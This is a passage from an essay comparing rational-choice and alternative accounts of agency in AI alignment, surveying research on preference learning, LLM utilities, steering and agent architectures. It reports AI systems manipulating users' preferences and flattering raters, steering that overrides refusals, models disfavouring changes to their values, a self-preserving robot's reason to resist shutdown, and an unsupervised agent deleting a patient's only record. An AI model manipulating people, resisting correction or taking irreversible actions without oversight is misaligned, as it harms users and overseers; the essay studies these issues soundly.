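Scientists normally prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and on this measure the absurd explanations do at least as well as the sensible one. We can turn the first explanation into the second by adding two minus signs, one to what Ana wants and one to how she plans. The last two are simpler still, because they need only a record of her behaviour, while the sensible explanation must also include which of her choices were mistakes and how bad each one was.

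That last claim is a conjecture, which they support with examples. Irrelevant numbers, such as the final digits of a person's social security number, can change how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's mistakes would have to include details like this. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which choices in Allais's lottery were rational, the answers differed, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument.

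People can still know what Ana wants. Her neighbour, for example, knows that she loves her father. Armstrong and Mindermann themselves argue that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what mistakes they tend to make, and that AI systems will need some of these assumptions too. They call these "normative assumptions" because no observation of behaviour can establish them.

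*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* proposes assuming that people make fairly good use of limited time, memory and attention. If Ana buys the first carer's alarm she sees after a night shift, we should put this down to tiredness and give more weight to a choice she made after a week's thought. This assumption rules out the possibility that Ana always does the opposite of what would serve her, since tiredness doesn't make anyone reliably wrong. It seems sensible, but it supports Armstrong and Mindermann more than it refutes them, because it is the kind of assumption they said we would need.

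We could also ask Ana, but her answer would be more behaviour to interpret, and we can learn from it only if we assume that she is honest and knows her own mind. These assumptions are usually true, and we are right to make them.

According to this objection, Ana may have a utility function, but an observer can't infer it from her behaviour without assuming something about what people are like. The objection doesn't depend on a relational or emotional account of agency, since it would apply equally to a hermit with no feelings. Relational accounts may help to explain where people get such assumptions, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that people learn some of their assumptions from those around them.

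### Systems that change what people want

Even if designers knew exactly what someone wanted, their system might change what that person wants. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) give an example in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Bob's AI system can either show him conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he rates being shown one at −100, but seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates each further one at +100. If the system then leaves him alone for a round, his original preferences return.

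Suppose that leaving him alone always scores 0, and that the system has ten rounds. Whether it should show him conspiracy theories depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose ratings count | Conspiracy theories in all ten rounds | Leaving him alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is in each round | −100 + (9 × 100) = 800 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | 0 |

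If the system maximises Bob's rating in each round, it takes a loss in the first round, breaks even in the second and is ahead from the third. Nobody designed it to manipulate him, but changing his mind is the best way to earn points, as the ramp was for the hospital robot. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems which maximise clicks over time come close to doing this.

They compare the usual training of language models to the last row of the table, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that flatters a rater or hides its weaknesses can win her approval by changing how she judges it. The comparison is loose, since a rater reads one answer and the system doesn't follow her for years, but it helps explain why such systems tend to flatter.

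The first row is safer for Bob because he was not yet a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his preferences. If he had been, the system would keep him one, even if he later began to have doubts. Serving only a person's original preferences can also make them miserable. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek has a great ambition to be a poet but will hate living as one. A system that served only his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and keep encouraging him however unhappy he was.

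Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find that each one either permits influence that people would object to or is too cautious to be very useful. One of the cautious objectives lets the system act only if every version of the person would consider its overall behaviour at least as good as doing nothing. In Bob's case, the system must always do nothing. A teacher who followed the same rule could never make a reluctant child practise the piano.

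Bob's numbers could also describe a child who hates her first piano lesson, loves all the later ones, and would stop caring about the piano if the lessons stopped. Most people would say that this influence was good for her, so nobody can tell from the numbers alone which influence is legitimate.

One could reply that the utility function should include how a person's preferences changed. Ana might be happy for an argument to change her mind but object to flattery doing so. She would then be ranking whole histories, including histories of her own preferences, as Jeffrey's smoker did in a simpler way. Carroll and colleagues allow for this. They write all but the last of their objectives as utility functions over the whole course of events, and they note that it would be useful to add people's preferences about how their preferences change. Their objection is therefore mainly to what designers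 put into the utility function. Removing the function from the design wouldn't solve the problem, since a system that maximised nothing could still turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues use invented examples, which prove that these failures can happen but don't show how often they do. They are also fairly hopeful. People manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of which wishes count, and Carroll and colleagues think AI assistants might learn to do this acceptably too.

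### Values and roles

The most direct attack on the rational-choice model in AI is *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, a paper by four researchers, one of whom was also lead author on the work about Bob. It argues that preferences are the wrong place to start, because people form them from reasons and values. "Ana prefers staying" leaves out whether she is being loyal, timid or sensible about money. A system that knows only her preference will have trouble predicting what she would want if a cousin offered to move in with her father, but it could make a better guess if it also knew she was staying out of loyalty.

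They describe her decision in three stages. She first evaluates the options separately by each value that matters to her, such as care, honesty and doing good work. Then she tries to weigh the results against each other, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she acts on whatever ranking she has. They mean this to describe how people often decide, and accept that people also act from habit.

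A defender of utility functions can answer that the function could take each value into account. The four researchers have two replies. The first is that a system can't detect a value such as helpfulness as simply as it detects the length of an answer. To judge whether an answer helped Ana, the system has to work out what she was trying to do. This makes the function hard to learn, but a large enough network might learn it anyway.

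Their other, more serious reply is that an assistant that uses a single number will fill the gap in Ana's ranking of her career and her father, and so push her in a direction she hasn't chosen. This objection applies to any single utility function, but it doesn't rule out numbers altogether, since a designer can keep the gap by using several utility functions. The researchers also accept that a single reward is fine for narrow tasks such as planning a journey, where most people are willing to trade time against comfort.

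For assistants that handle a wider range of tasks, the critics propose replacing the goal of satisfying preferences with the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows what Ana wants, or that what it learned from her shopping applies to her family. When she faces a hard choice, it helps her see the options clearly but leaves the decision to her. It respects the values behind her requests, and lets those values change without manipulating her. It also takes other people into account, so it might refuse to help her forge her father's signature.

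If Ana asked this assistant about the job at the hospital abroad, it might find out what home care costs, ask whether the hospital would hold the job for six months, and mention that she hasn't said what her father thinks. It wouldn't give her a number, such as 0.41, for how much she prefers to stay.

This ideal is attractive, and in some ways closer to current practice than it sounds. The researchers point out that raters seldom report what they would like for themselves. Engineers ask them whether an answer is helpful, truthful or harmless, which are already standards for an assistant. So designers could keep the raters and the reward model but change what they ask and how they interpret the results. They could also change whom they ask. If most raters don't notice a slur against a small group, a majority vote will teach the system that the slur is harmless, so it may be better to give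 more weight to the people it targets.

The ideal also leaves open the hardest question, which is how to distinguish manipulation from honest persuasion. The assistant has to do this to avoid manipulating Ana, and the case of Bob showed how hard the distinction is to define. People will also disagree about what a good assistant should do. For example, some will want one that argues with them, while others will find that insufferable. The four researchers think that the people affected should negotiate these standards, and that different assistants could follow different ones. That is reasonable, but a company will have to choose standards for its assistant before the negotiations finish.

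### Other people, and feelings

The objection to a single utility function and the points about Bob and about separating preferences from mistakes would all apply to someone who lived alone. Relational accounts add that other people help form what Ana wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* makes this point about preferences, which is a weaker claim than saying that relationships make her an agent.

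Rational-choice theorists have a standard way to represent concern for others, which is to let one person's utility depend on another's. Suppose staying is worth 3 to Ana and 8 to her father, considering only each one's own comfort, and leaving is worth 5 to her and 2 to him. If each of them also adds half of the other's total utility to their own, then:

U(Ana) = her comfort + ½ U(father)
U(father) = his comfort + ½ U(Ana)

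Solving these gives Ana a total of about 9.3 for staying and 8 for leaving, so she stays, although leaving would be more comfortable for her. The calculation needs a common scale for the two of them, which the axioms of utility theory don't provide. It also takes the weight of one half as given, which raises the problem of adaptive preferences again. If her aunts taught her that a daughter's comfort hardly counts, the weight will reflect that teaching, and an assistant that maximises her total will act on it.

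Emotional accounts raise the separate problem of how to handle feelings in the data. Carroll and colleagues note that methods for learning rewards pick up people's moods, appetites and passing temptations along with their lasting preferences, and cannot reliably separate them. One response is to treat feelings as errors and try to correct for them. That makes sense if Ana orders doughnuts after a bad shift and regrets them in the morning. But if her dread is partly a perception of how her father is doing, a designer who filters it out discards some of the best evidence about what matters to her.

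Ana could check her dread by asking what set it off. A system that learns from her choices often can't, because it has only the choices. If she closes the window when the assistant mentions care homes, the log will show that she disliked the answer. The answer may have been bad, or it may have been a good one that frightened her.

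## Do today's AI systems fit any of these accounts of agency?

Ana's assistant learned from other people's choices, but it also makes choices, at least in the sense that it writes one answer when it could have written another. Researchers have begun to study such choices with the methods economists use on people, mostly in large language models, the systems behind assistants like hers. When they say that a model prefers something, they usually mean only that the model reliably picks it.

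### Do the choices form a ranking?

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compiled 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot, or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, asked which it would prefer, and told it to answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would be counted as indifferent. They tested 18 open-source models and five proprietary ones, and looked closely at GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since replaced with stronger models.

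They then fitted utilities to the answers. A model may answer the same question differently on different occasions, so each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a spread σ(x). The probability that the model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²))

Φ converts a number into a probability using the bell curve, and gives 0.5 when the two average utilities are equal. If a parrot has an average utility of 1 and a kayak has 0, both with a spread of 1, the model should pick the parrot about 76 per cent of the time.

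Such utilities fitted the answers of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle, compared with 25 per cent if a coin toss decided each pair. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its prizes, as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

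Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have value systems "in a meaningful sense". Some of the values were alarming. They calculated, for example, that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

Mazeika and colleagues' method could hardly detect a missing ranking like Ana's between her career and her father, because a model without a ranking still had to answer "A" or "B". In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare the lives of people in 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, it favoured some countries over others. When they added "no preference" as a midpoint, it chose that in every comparison. They scored the answers differently from Mazeika and colleagues, so we can't compare the two papers' numbers directly, but both of the scales described here come from Khan and colleagues'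 own study.

They also gave 180 survey questions to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large, all now old models. Reversing the order of the answer options, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than people in different countries typically differ.

GPT-4o only filled in two questionnaires, and neither is better evidence than the other of what it would do. One could discount the "no preference" answers because that is the respectable thing to say about human lives, and companies train models to give respectable answers. A hospital manager, for example, might tick "no preference" between doctors from two countries and still hire from the same one every time. But we trust her hiring over her questionnaire because hiring is something she actually does.

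Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, therefore made models carry out their choices. They tested 20 models, of which GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were the most capable, though OpenAI and Anthropic have both since released stronger ones. In one experiment, models chose between a task and another of the same kind that was twice as long. Most favoured the shorter one more when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another, models chose which of two questions to answer, and all 20 strongly avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome.

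Wang and colleagues say these choices had real consequences for the models. That assumes a longer task is worse for a model, which we don't know. Still, a model's behavior after choosing is better evidence than a bare "A" or "B".

More capable models again had fewer cycles. For the questions, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67 across all 20 models, and −0.60 without some weaker models that strongly favoured whichever option came in a particular position. In a similar experiment with tasks from various occupations, the correlation was only −0.25 after Wang and colleagues excluded such models, and with 13 models left, that could easily be chance. They prefer the results for all 20 models, arguing that a choice that depends on position is incoherent whatever causes it. They are right, but a model that learns to ignore the order of its options has not necessarily acquired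 more settled values.

### Does a model consult its utilities?

The order of words in a dictionary covers every pair and never forms a cycle, so we could give each word a number that perfectly predicts which of any two comes first. But the dictionary doesn't want anything, and nobody used those numbers to print it.

A language model's answers could form a ranking in a less trivial way, even if the model never consulted one. It has learned from an enormous amount of human writing, and might answer each question roughly as a decent person in a story would. People mostly rank health above illness and more money above less, so the answers would mostly fit together. The utilities would then summarise the model's choices, as Samuelson thought they summarised people's, but would not help produce them.

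Researchers can look for something more by testing whether preferred outcomes motivate a model. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) did this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5, but left out the strongest models because of the cost. They first repeated the forced-choice method, and the utilities they fitted to the models' choices correctly predicted about 94 per cent of the choices they had held back.

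They then gave each model writing tasks, such as an essay or the abstract of a grant proposal, and told it that it was in a competition. If its piece won, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. One prompt offered an outcome that the model ranked highly and the other an outcome that it ranked low. A panel of other models, which saw only the finished pieces, picked the better one. Zhou and Ackerman also tried other changes to the prompt:

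| First prompt | Second prompt | How often the piece from the first prompt won |
|---|---|---|
| Offers a high-ranked outcome | Offers a low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to do its best | Doesn't | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Offers a harmful outcome | Offers no outcome | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better essays when something prompted them to, and the panel could tell. But three things made no reliable difference to the essays: outcomes the models ranked highly, a bigger gap in utility between the two outcomes, and letting the models reason before writing.

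A conscientious nurse who cares a great deal about charities might also keep equally good notes whichever charity her ward was raising money for, but calling her world-class wouldn't improve them. The last row shows that some outcomes do matter, since the models wrote worse for causes that their training had probably taught them to avoid. Zhou and Ackerman also mention a study by Slama and others in which models' preferences showed up in their donation advice and in what they refused to do. These preferences therefore affect some behaviour, but much less of it than Ana's do. Because she cares about her father, she chooses to stay, and also gets up at six on her day off to catch the bus.

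Another approach is to look inside the network. Mazeika and colleagues recovered a model's utilities with a probe, a simple formula that predicts something from a network's internal activity. This doesn't show that the model acts on those utilities, because a network may contain information that it doesn't use. Similarly, you can roughly estimate how hard a car is working from the temperature of its engine, but heating the engine with a blowtorch won't make the car go faster.

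Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, went on to alter the activity. They worked with Gemma-3-27B, a fairly small open model from Google, and proceeded like this:

1. They had Gemma choose between pairs of tasks and fitted a utility to each task.
2. They found a direction in its internal activity that tracked those utilities. On tasks that the probe had never seen, the correlation was about 0.87.
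3. They pushed the activity along that direction while Gemma processed the words of one task, and pushed it the opposite way for the other task.

Gemma chose a given task about 1 per cent or about 99 per cent of the time, depending on the direction of the push. An equally strong push in a random direction had no effect. This is strong evidence that something in Gemma functions as a utility when it chooses between tasks. This result doesn't contradict Zhou and Ackerman, who studied how well other models worked toward outcomes in the wider world.

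It is less clear whose utility this is. When Gilg and colleagues told Gemma to play an evil character, the probe began to rate harmful text above harmless text. A similar probe fitted to a system that only analyses text didn't reverse, so the wording of the conversation probably doesn't explain the change. They also looked for a set of preferences behind all the model's characters and found no clear sign of one.

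A rational-choice agent consists of its preferences. If a line of instructions can replace most of Gemma's preferences, then either Gemma is a single agent that doesn't fit the model, or the network can run many short-lived agents that do. Ana also behaves differently on the ward and at her father's, but she keeps the same memories and obligations in both places.

Researchers also have to account for how a model plans. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in a game with several rounds, the value of a move depends on what the model expects its partner to do, so the same preferences can lead to different moves. Armstrong and Mindermann described the same problem in inferring people's preferences.

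### Can a model reflect on its preferences?

An AI assistant asked whether it has any biases will probably write a thoughtful paragraph about them. Because it has learned from the writing of many thoughtful people, the paragraph alone is little evidence of what its biases are. The assistant is reporting its own dispositions only if what it writes depends on them. Engineers could test this by secretly training a cautious model to take risks and then asking it to describe itself. If it still called itself cautious, it would only be repeating what AI models usually say about themselves.

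Criticism and revision need a further test. Suppose a model writes that it has been flattering Ana and ought to stop. If it has revised anything, its behaviour should change as well as its words, so it should flatter her less when the subject is her cooking.

Most of the evidence suggests that models' reports of their own preferences are unreliable. According to Mazeika and colleagues, GPT-4o may deny favouring one country's people over another's when asked outright. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) had models choose actions with uncertain results, and found that preferences inferred from these choices described later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) similarly compares models' dispositions with what they say when asked, and cites earlier work that also found large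 differences. Wang and colleagues mention a study by Huang and others in which different models professed almost identical values but often did not behave accordingly. We would expect this if the models had all learned the same description of a good assistant.

People also misdescribe themselves. Ana's manager, for example, sincerely believes that she has no favourites. So a system whose words don't match its behaviour may still be able to reflect, but the mismatch means we shouldn't treat its words as evidence that it can.

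Writing out reasons can change what models choose. Khan and colleagues had models rate job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values. They sometimes asked the models to explain their reasoning before giving a rating. This changed the ratings considerably for several of the contrasts, most of all for the one between a long-term and a short-term outlook. The models resemble Ana in this, since she may change her mind while explaining her thinking to a friend. But a detached deliberator is supposed to correct herself, and the experiment could not show whether the ratings given after an explanation were better than those given without one.

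Such a change may also be brief. A language model's trained parameters normally stay the same while it answers, so its revised view lasts only as long as the reasons remain in the text it is working from. Engineers can let it save notes and read them later, which would help the change last. By contrast, Ana may decide on Sunday to let money count for less, and can still find the salary less tempting on Thursday even if she has forgotten the arguments.

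Mazeika and colleagues also tested for something that looks like a second-order desire. They described futures in which a model would reverse its current ranking of two outcomes, and measured how the model ranked those futures. Larger models tended more strongly to rank futures with bigger reversals lower.

Even a rational-choice agent that can't reflect has a reason to keep the preferences it has, as we saw with Ana's preference for leaving, so this finding doesn't show that larger models stand by their values. Ana wouldn't want a pill that made her stop caring about her father. She may have examined that love and decided that it deserves its place in her life, or she may simply see that she would visit him less if she took the pill. The test would give the same result in both cases. Mazeika and colleagues also say the test doesn't show that today's models actively resist changes to their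 values.

Engineers changed one model's values by training it to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. This made it less politically biased, even in situations outside its training. But the model played no part in criticising its own values, which the engineers did for it.

### Evaluation and emotion

A model has to represent fear to write a story about a frightened child, just as a nurse can recognise a patient's fear without being afraid. So if researchers find that part of a network responds to fear, they have shown only that the network recognises it. To show that something in the network functions as fear, they would need to find a state that arises when the model's own task becomes risky and that, when artificially strengthened, makes the model more careful.

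Gilg and colleagues draw a similar distinction about preferences. A system can represent ice cream as cold, which describes it, or as good, which evaluates it. The direction they found in Gemma seems to be evaluative, because it changes with what the model currently favours and controls which task it picks. Pushing along this direction also overrode the model's refusals of harmful requests and made it less likely to flag ethical problems in long prompts. This is a little like de Sousa's claim that emotions affect what people notice, since changing how favourably the model rated things also changed what it mentioned.

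This direction helps Gemma choose, as emotions help people choose, and it can be compared to a somatic marker, which makes a person drop a bad option before thinking it over. But the direction only distinguishes better from worse, so it isn't yet evidence of fear or anger. Ana's dread and resentment are both unpleasant, yet dread gets her onto the bus, while resentment makes her consider staying at home. A single scale from bad to good can't capture that difference, or produce by itself the patterns of connected emotions that Helm described.

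When Wang and colleagues let models write whatever they liked, the models mostly wrote contemplative essays on subjects such as memory and silence. The researchers then wrote questions calling for such essays, and found that models nearly always preferred these to questions that real people had asked. They call this "leisure"-seeking, in inverted commas, and take no position on the separate question of whether models have experiences.

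Zhou and Ackerman are a little bolder. They say that in people, preferences that motivate also come with good or bad feelings. Since the preferences they measured didn't motivate the models, one might suppose that the feelings were missing too. This argument is weak because motivation and feeling can each occur without the other. A depressed person can feel wretched and do nothing about it, and a robot vacuum cleaner moves toward dust although hardly anyone thinks it feels a desire to.

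### Capacities or attributions?

In a working paper that they updated in July 2026, Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, avoid a single test for being an agent. They list seven capacities that a system can have to different degrees:

- Representation: it detects its surroundings, its own state and the behaviours available to it.
- Goal-directedness: it has goals or values and uses its resources to pursue them.
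- Expectation: it assigns expected values to its possible behaviours.
- Decision-making: it selects and starts a behaviour.
- Planning and self-monitoring: it works out a sequence of actions and carries it through.
- Learning: it notices when things don't go as expected and adjusts.
- Autonomy: it does all this more or less without outside control.

The larva of a sponge can swim towards light, dodge immediate threats and settle in a good spot on a reef, but it can't plan. Chai and Railton are willing to call it an agent of a very limited kind. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, but no such capacities would explain where it ended up. Today's AI agents have much greater capacities for agency than the larva, especially for forming plans and subgoals, but Chai and Railton point out that people still set most of the agents' final goals.

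The core of this list describes something close to the rational-choice agent, which also has values, expectations and a way of choosing. Chai and Railton put self-reflection, emotion, joint planning and self-regulation by norms on a further list, for more sophisticated agents. De Sousa would probably say that emotion belongs on the basic list, because a system that could represent everything around it would still need something to make a few of those things stand out. The basic list, unlike the one for more sophisticated agents, is atomistic in the sense that one can describe all seven capacities without mentioning any other agent.

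In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle attack this whole approach. They argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, and sometimes to things, rather than something inside an individual, and that it goes together with being accountable for what happens. The grammar of some languages, such as Samoan, can show whom a speaker regards as the active participant in an event, so anthropologists can study who counts as an agent and in what situations. In one study of people using chatbots, some treated the chatbot as an agent and others didn't. Timaite and Castelle think researchers should ask when and why this happens. They consider it nonsensical to say that AI models have "increasing agency", as if agency were a quantity.

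They go further than most relational theorists, who make their constitutive claim only about autonomy. They also have a practical worry. Suppose Ana's father asks an AI assistant about his tablets and it tells him the wrong dose. If the company that sells the assistant has persuaded everyone that it is an agent, the company can blame the assistant for the mistake.

But people's attributions can't explain much of what a system does when nobody is watching. Suppose the hospital leaves an AI agent running overnight to remove duplicate patient records. It deletes 300 duplicates, but also the only copy of Ana's father's file, which it has mistaken for another. Nobody knows until the day shift arrives, so what people then think about the system can't have caused the deletion. To explain it, an engineer would look at the system's instructions, how it represented the two files, and whether it checked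 its own work. The last two are capacities on Chai and Railton's list.

Timaite and Castelle could answer that somebody gave the system permission to delete files because they already thought it could act alone. That explains why the system was alone with the records. People's attributions can also affect a system more directly, through its instructions. Models wrote better when Zhou and Ackerman called them world-class, and a model began to favour harmful tasks when Gilg and colleagues told it to be evil. But the words had these effects whether or not anyone believed them, and an atomist can accept that words are causes of what a model does.

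Timaite and Castelle's better answer is that, instead of explaining the deletion, they are asking what makes it somebody's act, for which somebody has to answer. Chai and Railton's seven capacities don't settle that question. A two-year-old has most of those capacities to some degree, but nobody holds her responsible for breaking a vase. If Timaite and Castelle mean agency in this sense, they and Chai and Railton are mostly talking about different things.

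They would still have to give up the claim that treating agency as a property of an individual is incoherent. Sponge larvae were settling on reefs long before people existed to attribute anything to them. Attributions can also be mistaken. A slaveholder who regarded a man as a mere tool was wrong about that man, and it is hard to say what the slaveholder was wrong about if agency is only a status that others confer.

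After the deletion, the hospital will need both kinds of account. The engineer has to find out why the system confused the two files, so that it doesn't happen again. Somebody also has to tell Ana and explain why a program could delete a patient's record without asking anyone. A high score for autonomy wouldn't excuse the people who left the system unsupervised, because they would have had even more reason to expect it to do things nobody had told it to do.

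## How have AI agents been built on other accounts of agency?

An engineer replacing the program that deleted Ana's father's file could build another maximiser with a better score, perhaps one that loses points for deleting a patient's only record. Researchers have also designed agents based on other accounts of how agents decide. Some of these agents choose without using a utility function. Others maximise a utility function that includes something new, such as the agent's bodily needs or other people's interests. Engineers have used a few of these designs for decades, while others exist only in simulations or as proposals.

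### Agents that commit to plans

In 1987, Michael Bratman argued that an intention settles what a person will do in a way that a desire can't. Ana may want to spend Saturday with her father and also want the money from an extra shift. Once she intends to visit him, she stops comparing the two, looks up the bus times and turns down the shift. People need intentions because they have limited time to think, and because they and others need to rely on their plans.

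Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff based a design for software agents on this idea in the 1990s, known as the belief-desire-intention architecture. As Srinivasa and Deshmukh describe it, the agent's beliefs are its information about its surroundings, which may be wrong. Its desires are goals it might pursue, and its intentions are goals it has committed to, each with a plan from a library that people or another program have written. A typical agent repeats this loop:

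1. Update its beliefs using whatever has just happened.
2. Find the goals and plans that fit those beliefs.
3. Commit to some of them, which become its intentions.
4. Carry out the next step of an intention.
5. Drop any intention that it has achieved or can no longer achieve.

If a hospital robot delivering medicine finds the lift out of order, it keeps its goal and switches to the plan that uses the ramp. It drops the goal if the patient has gone home.

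A designer has to decide how often an agent should reconsider its plan. David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991 with a simulated grid on which holes appeared and disappeared, and an agent scored points by reaching a hole in time. Bold agents finished each plan before reconsidering, while cautious agents reconsidered after every step. Bold agents did better when the grid changed slowly, because they wasted less time thinking, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, because bold ones kept heading for holes that had disappeared. An agent could also do well by keeping to its plan until something relevant happened, such as its target disappearing.

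These are working systems. Rao and Georgeff reported trials of one at Sydney airport, where it helped to sequence arriving aircraft. Such an agent can choose without calculating utilities, although some designers use expected utility to pick its intentions. One could still invent a utility function to fit its behaviour, but as we saw, one can do that for any behaviour. Kinny and Georgeff, however, judged their agents by points, so their experiments support keeping to plans as a way to maximise a score.

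Designers can also give an agent obligations and prohibitions, and leave it free to decide within those limits. A large enough reward can outweigh a penalty in a score, but no reward can outweigh a prohibition. If a robot only loses 50 points for entering an operating theatre and gains 60 for a quick delivery, it will go through the theatre.

### Agents with needs

Somebody has to tell a reward-maximising robot what a delivery is worth, but nobody tells an animal what food is worth. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, try to explain where an animal's rewards come from. They begin with homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar within narrow limits. Each quantity has a set point, h\*. In the simplest version of their theory, the animal's drive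 is its distance from that point, and the reward for an outcome that adds k units is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

D(h) = |h\* − h|
r = D(h) − D(h + k)

Suppose the set point is 10 and the animal eats three units of food:

- At level 6, it moves from 4 units away to 1 unit away, so it earns 4 − 1 = 3.
- At level 9, it moves from 1 unit away to 2 units away, because it overshoots. It earns 1 − 2 = −1, so the same meal is now a punishment.

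Keramati and Gutkin also allow the drive to grow faster than the distance. In one version that meets their conditions, we calculate the drive by raising the distance for each need to the fourth power, adding the results and taking the square root. An animal that is two units short of food and has no other needs then gets a reward of 3 for eating one unit. If it is also three units short of water, the same food gives a reward of only about 0.8. This fits the observation that one strong need makes animals less interested in satisfying others.

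An agent that simply added up these rewards could let itself go hungry. Suppose an animal at level 6 can either eat four units today or go hungry, fall to level 2, and eat eight units tomorrow. Eating today earns it 4, and waiting earns it −4 + 8 = 4. If tomorrow's rewards count for half as much, the totals are 4 and 0, so it eats today. Keramati and Gutkin prove more generally that if an agent discounts later rewards, the behaviour that earns it the most reward also keeps it closest to its set points over time, with later deviations discounted too.

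They tested the theory by simulating experiments that others had done on animals. In one, animals were given a signal and then injected with alcohol, which lowers body temperature. They learned to counteract the cooling when the signal came, and so did the simulated agent. In another, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to their mouths, but not one that delivered it straight to their stomachs. The model reproduces this on the assumption that animals estimate from taste how much a drink will help. The same assumption could explain why animals seek out saccharine, which has no calories. These are good results, though fitting known findings is easier than predicting new ones.

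*Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* applies the approach to diet using large neural networks. Its agent also maximises the discounted sum of its rewards. Homeostatic learning makes the value of an outcome depend on the agent's condition, but it is still a form of reward maximisation.

In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed making robots from soft, easily damaged materials with sensors throughout, so that the robots would have to look after themselves to keep working. They hoped that such a robot might evaluate things by how they affected its own condition, and that this could be a step towards something like feeling. Unlike the animals in Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, whose starvation is only a low number, these robots would stop working if they were torn.

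This is probably not enough for anything to matter to the robot. A car also stops working without oil, but nobody thinks this matters to the car. Man and Damasio could correctly answer that a car doesn't monitor and regulate itself as a living body does, though a modern car does some of this. The approach also has a practical drawback, because a robot that acts to preserve itself has a reason to stop people from switching it off, which designers of other systems are trying hard to avoid.

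### Agents that identify with others

In *AI and the Sense of Self*, Srinivasa and Deshmukh (2022) retell a joke from Amartya Sen. A stranger asks a local man the way to the railway station. The man points to the post office instead and asks the stranger to post a letter on the way. The stranger agrees, intending to open the letter and see whether it contains anything valuable. Sen's point was that such exchanges would be common if people strictly maximised their own interests.

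Srinivasa and Deshmukh suggest that people behave better than this because their sense of self extends to others, as when parents identify with their children. In their model, an agent identifies with a set of people, groups or causes, each at some distance d from itself. A number γ between 0 and 1 determines how quickly the agent's concern fades with distance. The agent's utility is a weighted average of everyone's payoffs, with a weight of 1 on its own payoff and γᵈ on each of the others.

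They apply this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Now let w be the weight that a player puts on the other's payoff. We can leave out the division that turns the total into an average, since it is the same for every outcome:

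| The agent's choice | If the other cooperates | If the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + w |

If the other cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + 3w > 5, that is, when w > 2/3. If the other defects, cooperating is better when 5w > 1 + w, that is, when w > 1/4. So when w is more than 2/3, the agent should cooperate whatever the other does.

For weights between 1/4 and 2/3, the agent should cooperate with someone who defects and defect against someone who cooperates. This is nearly the opposite of what most people consider fair. If γ is 0.8, the agent gives a weight of 0.8 to someone at distance 1 and always cooperates with them. But it gives only 0.64 to someone at distance 2, and will defect against that person if it expects them to cooperate.

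Srinivasa and Deshmukh report a lower threshold of 1/3 for their version of the game, with payoffs of 10, 6, 1 and 0. They get this figure by treating the other player's two moves as equally likely. With a weight of 1/2, an agent in their game would still defect if it were sure the other player would cooperate, since it would get 10 for defecting and 6 + 3 = 9 for cooperating.

This agent still maximises a utility function, one that includes other people's welfare. In Sen's terms, it can act from sympathy, because its own utility rises when others do well, but it cannot act from commitment.

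Concern for others doesn't guarantee fairness either. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Suppose the sum is $10 and the proposer puts a weight of 0.9 on the other's payoff. An even split is worth 5 + (0.9 × 5) = 9.5 to her, less than the 10 she gets from keeping everything. If the other player identifies with her too, he will accept getting nothing, because he values her $10. *Modelling the Dynamics of Identity and Fairness in Ultimatum Game* (2024) first tested such agents in the game and then added a separate notion of fairness, which they seem to need, given this arithmetic.

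### Relational proposals

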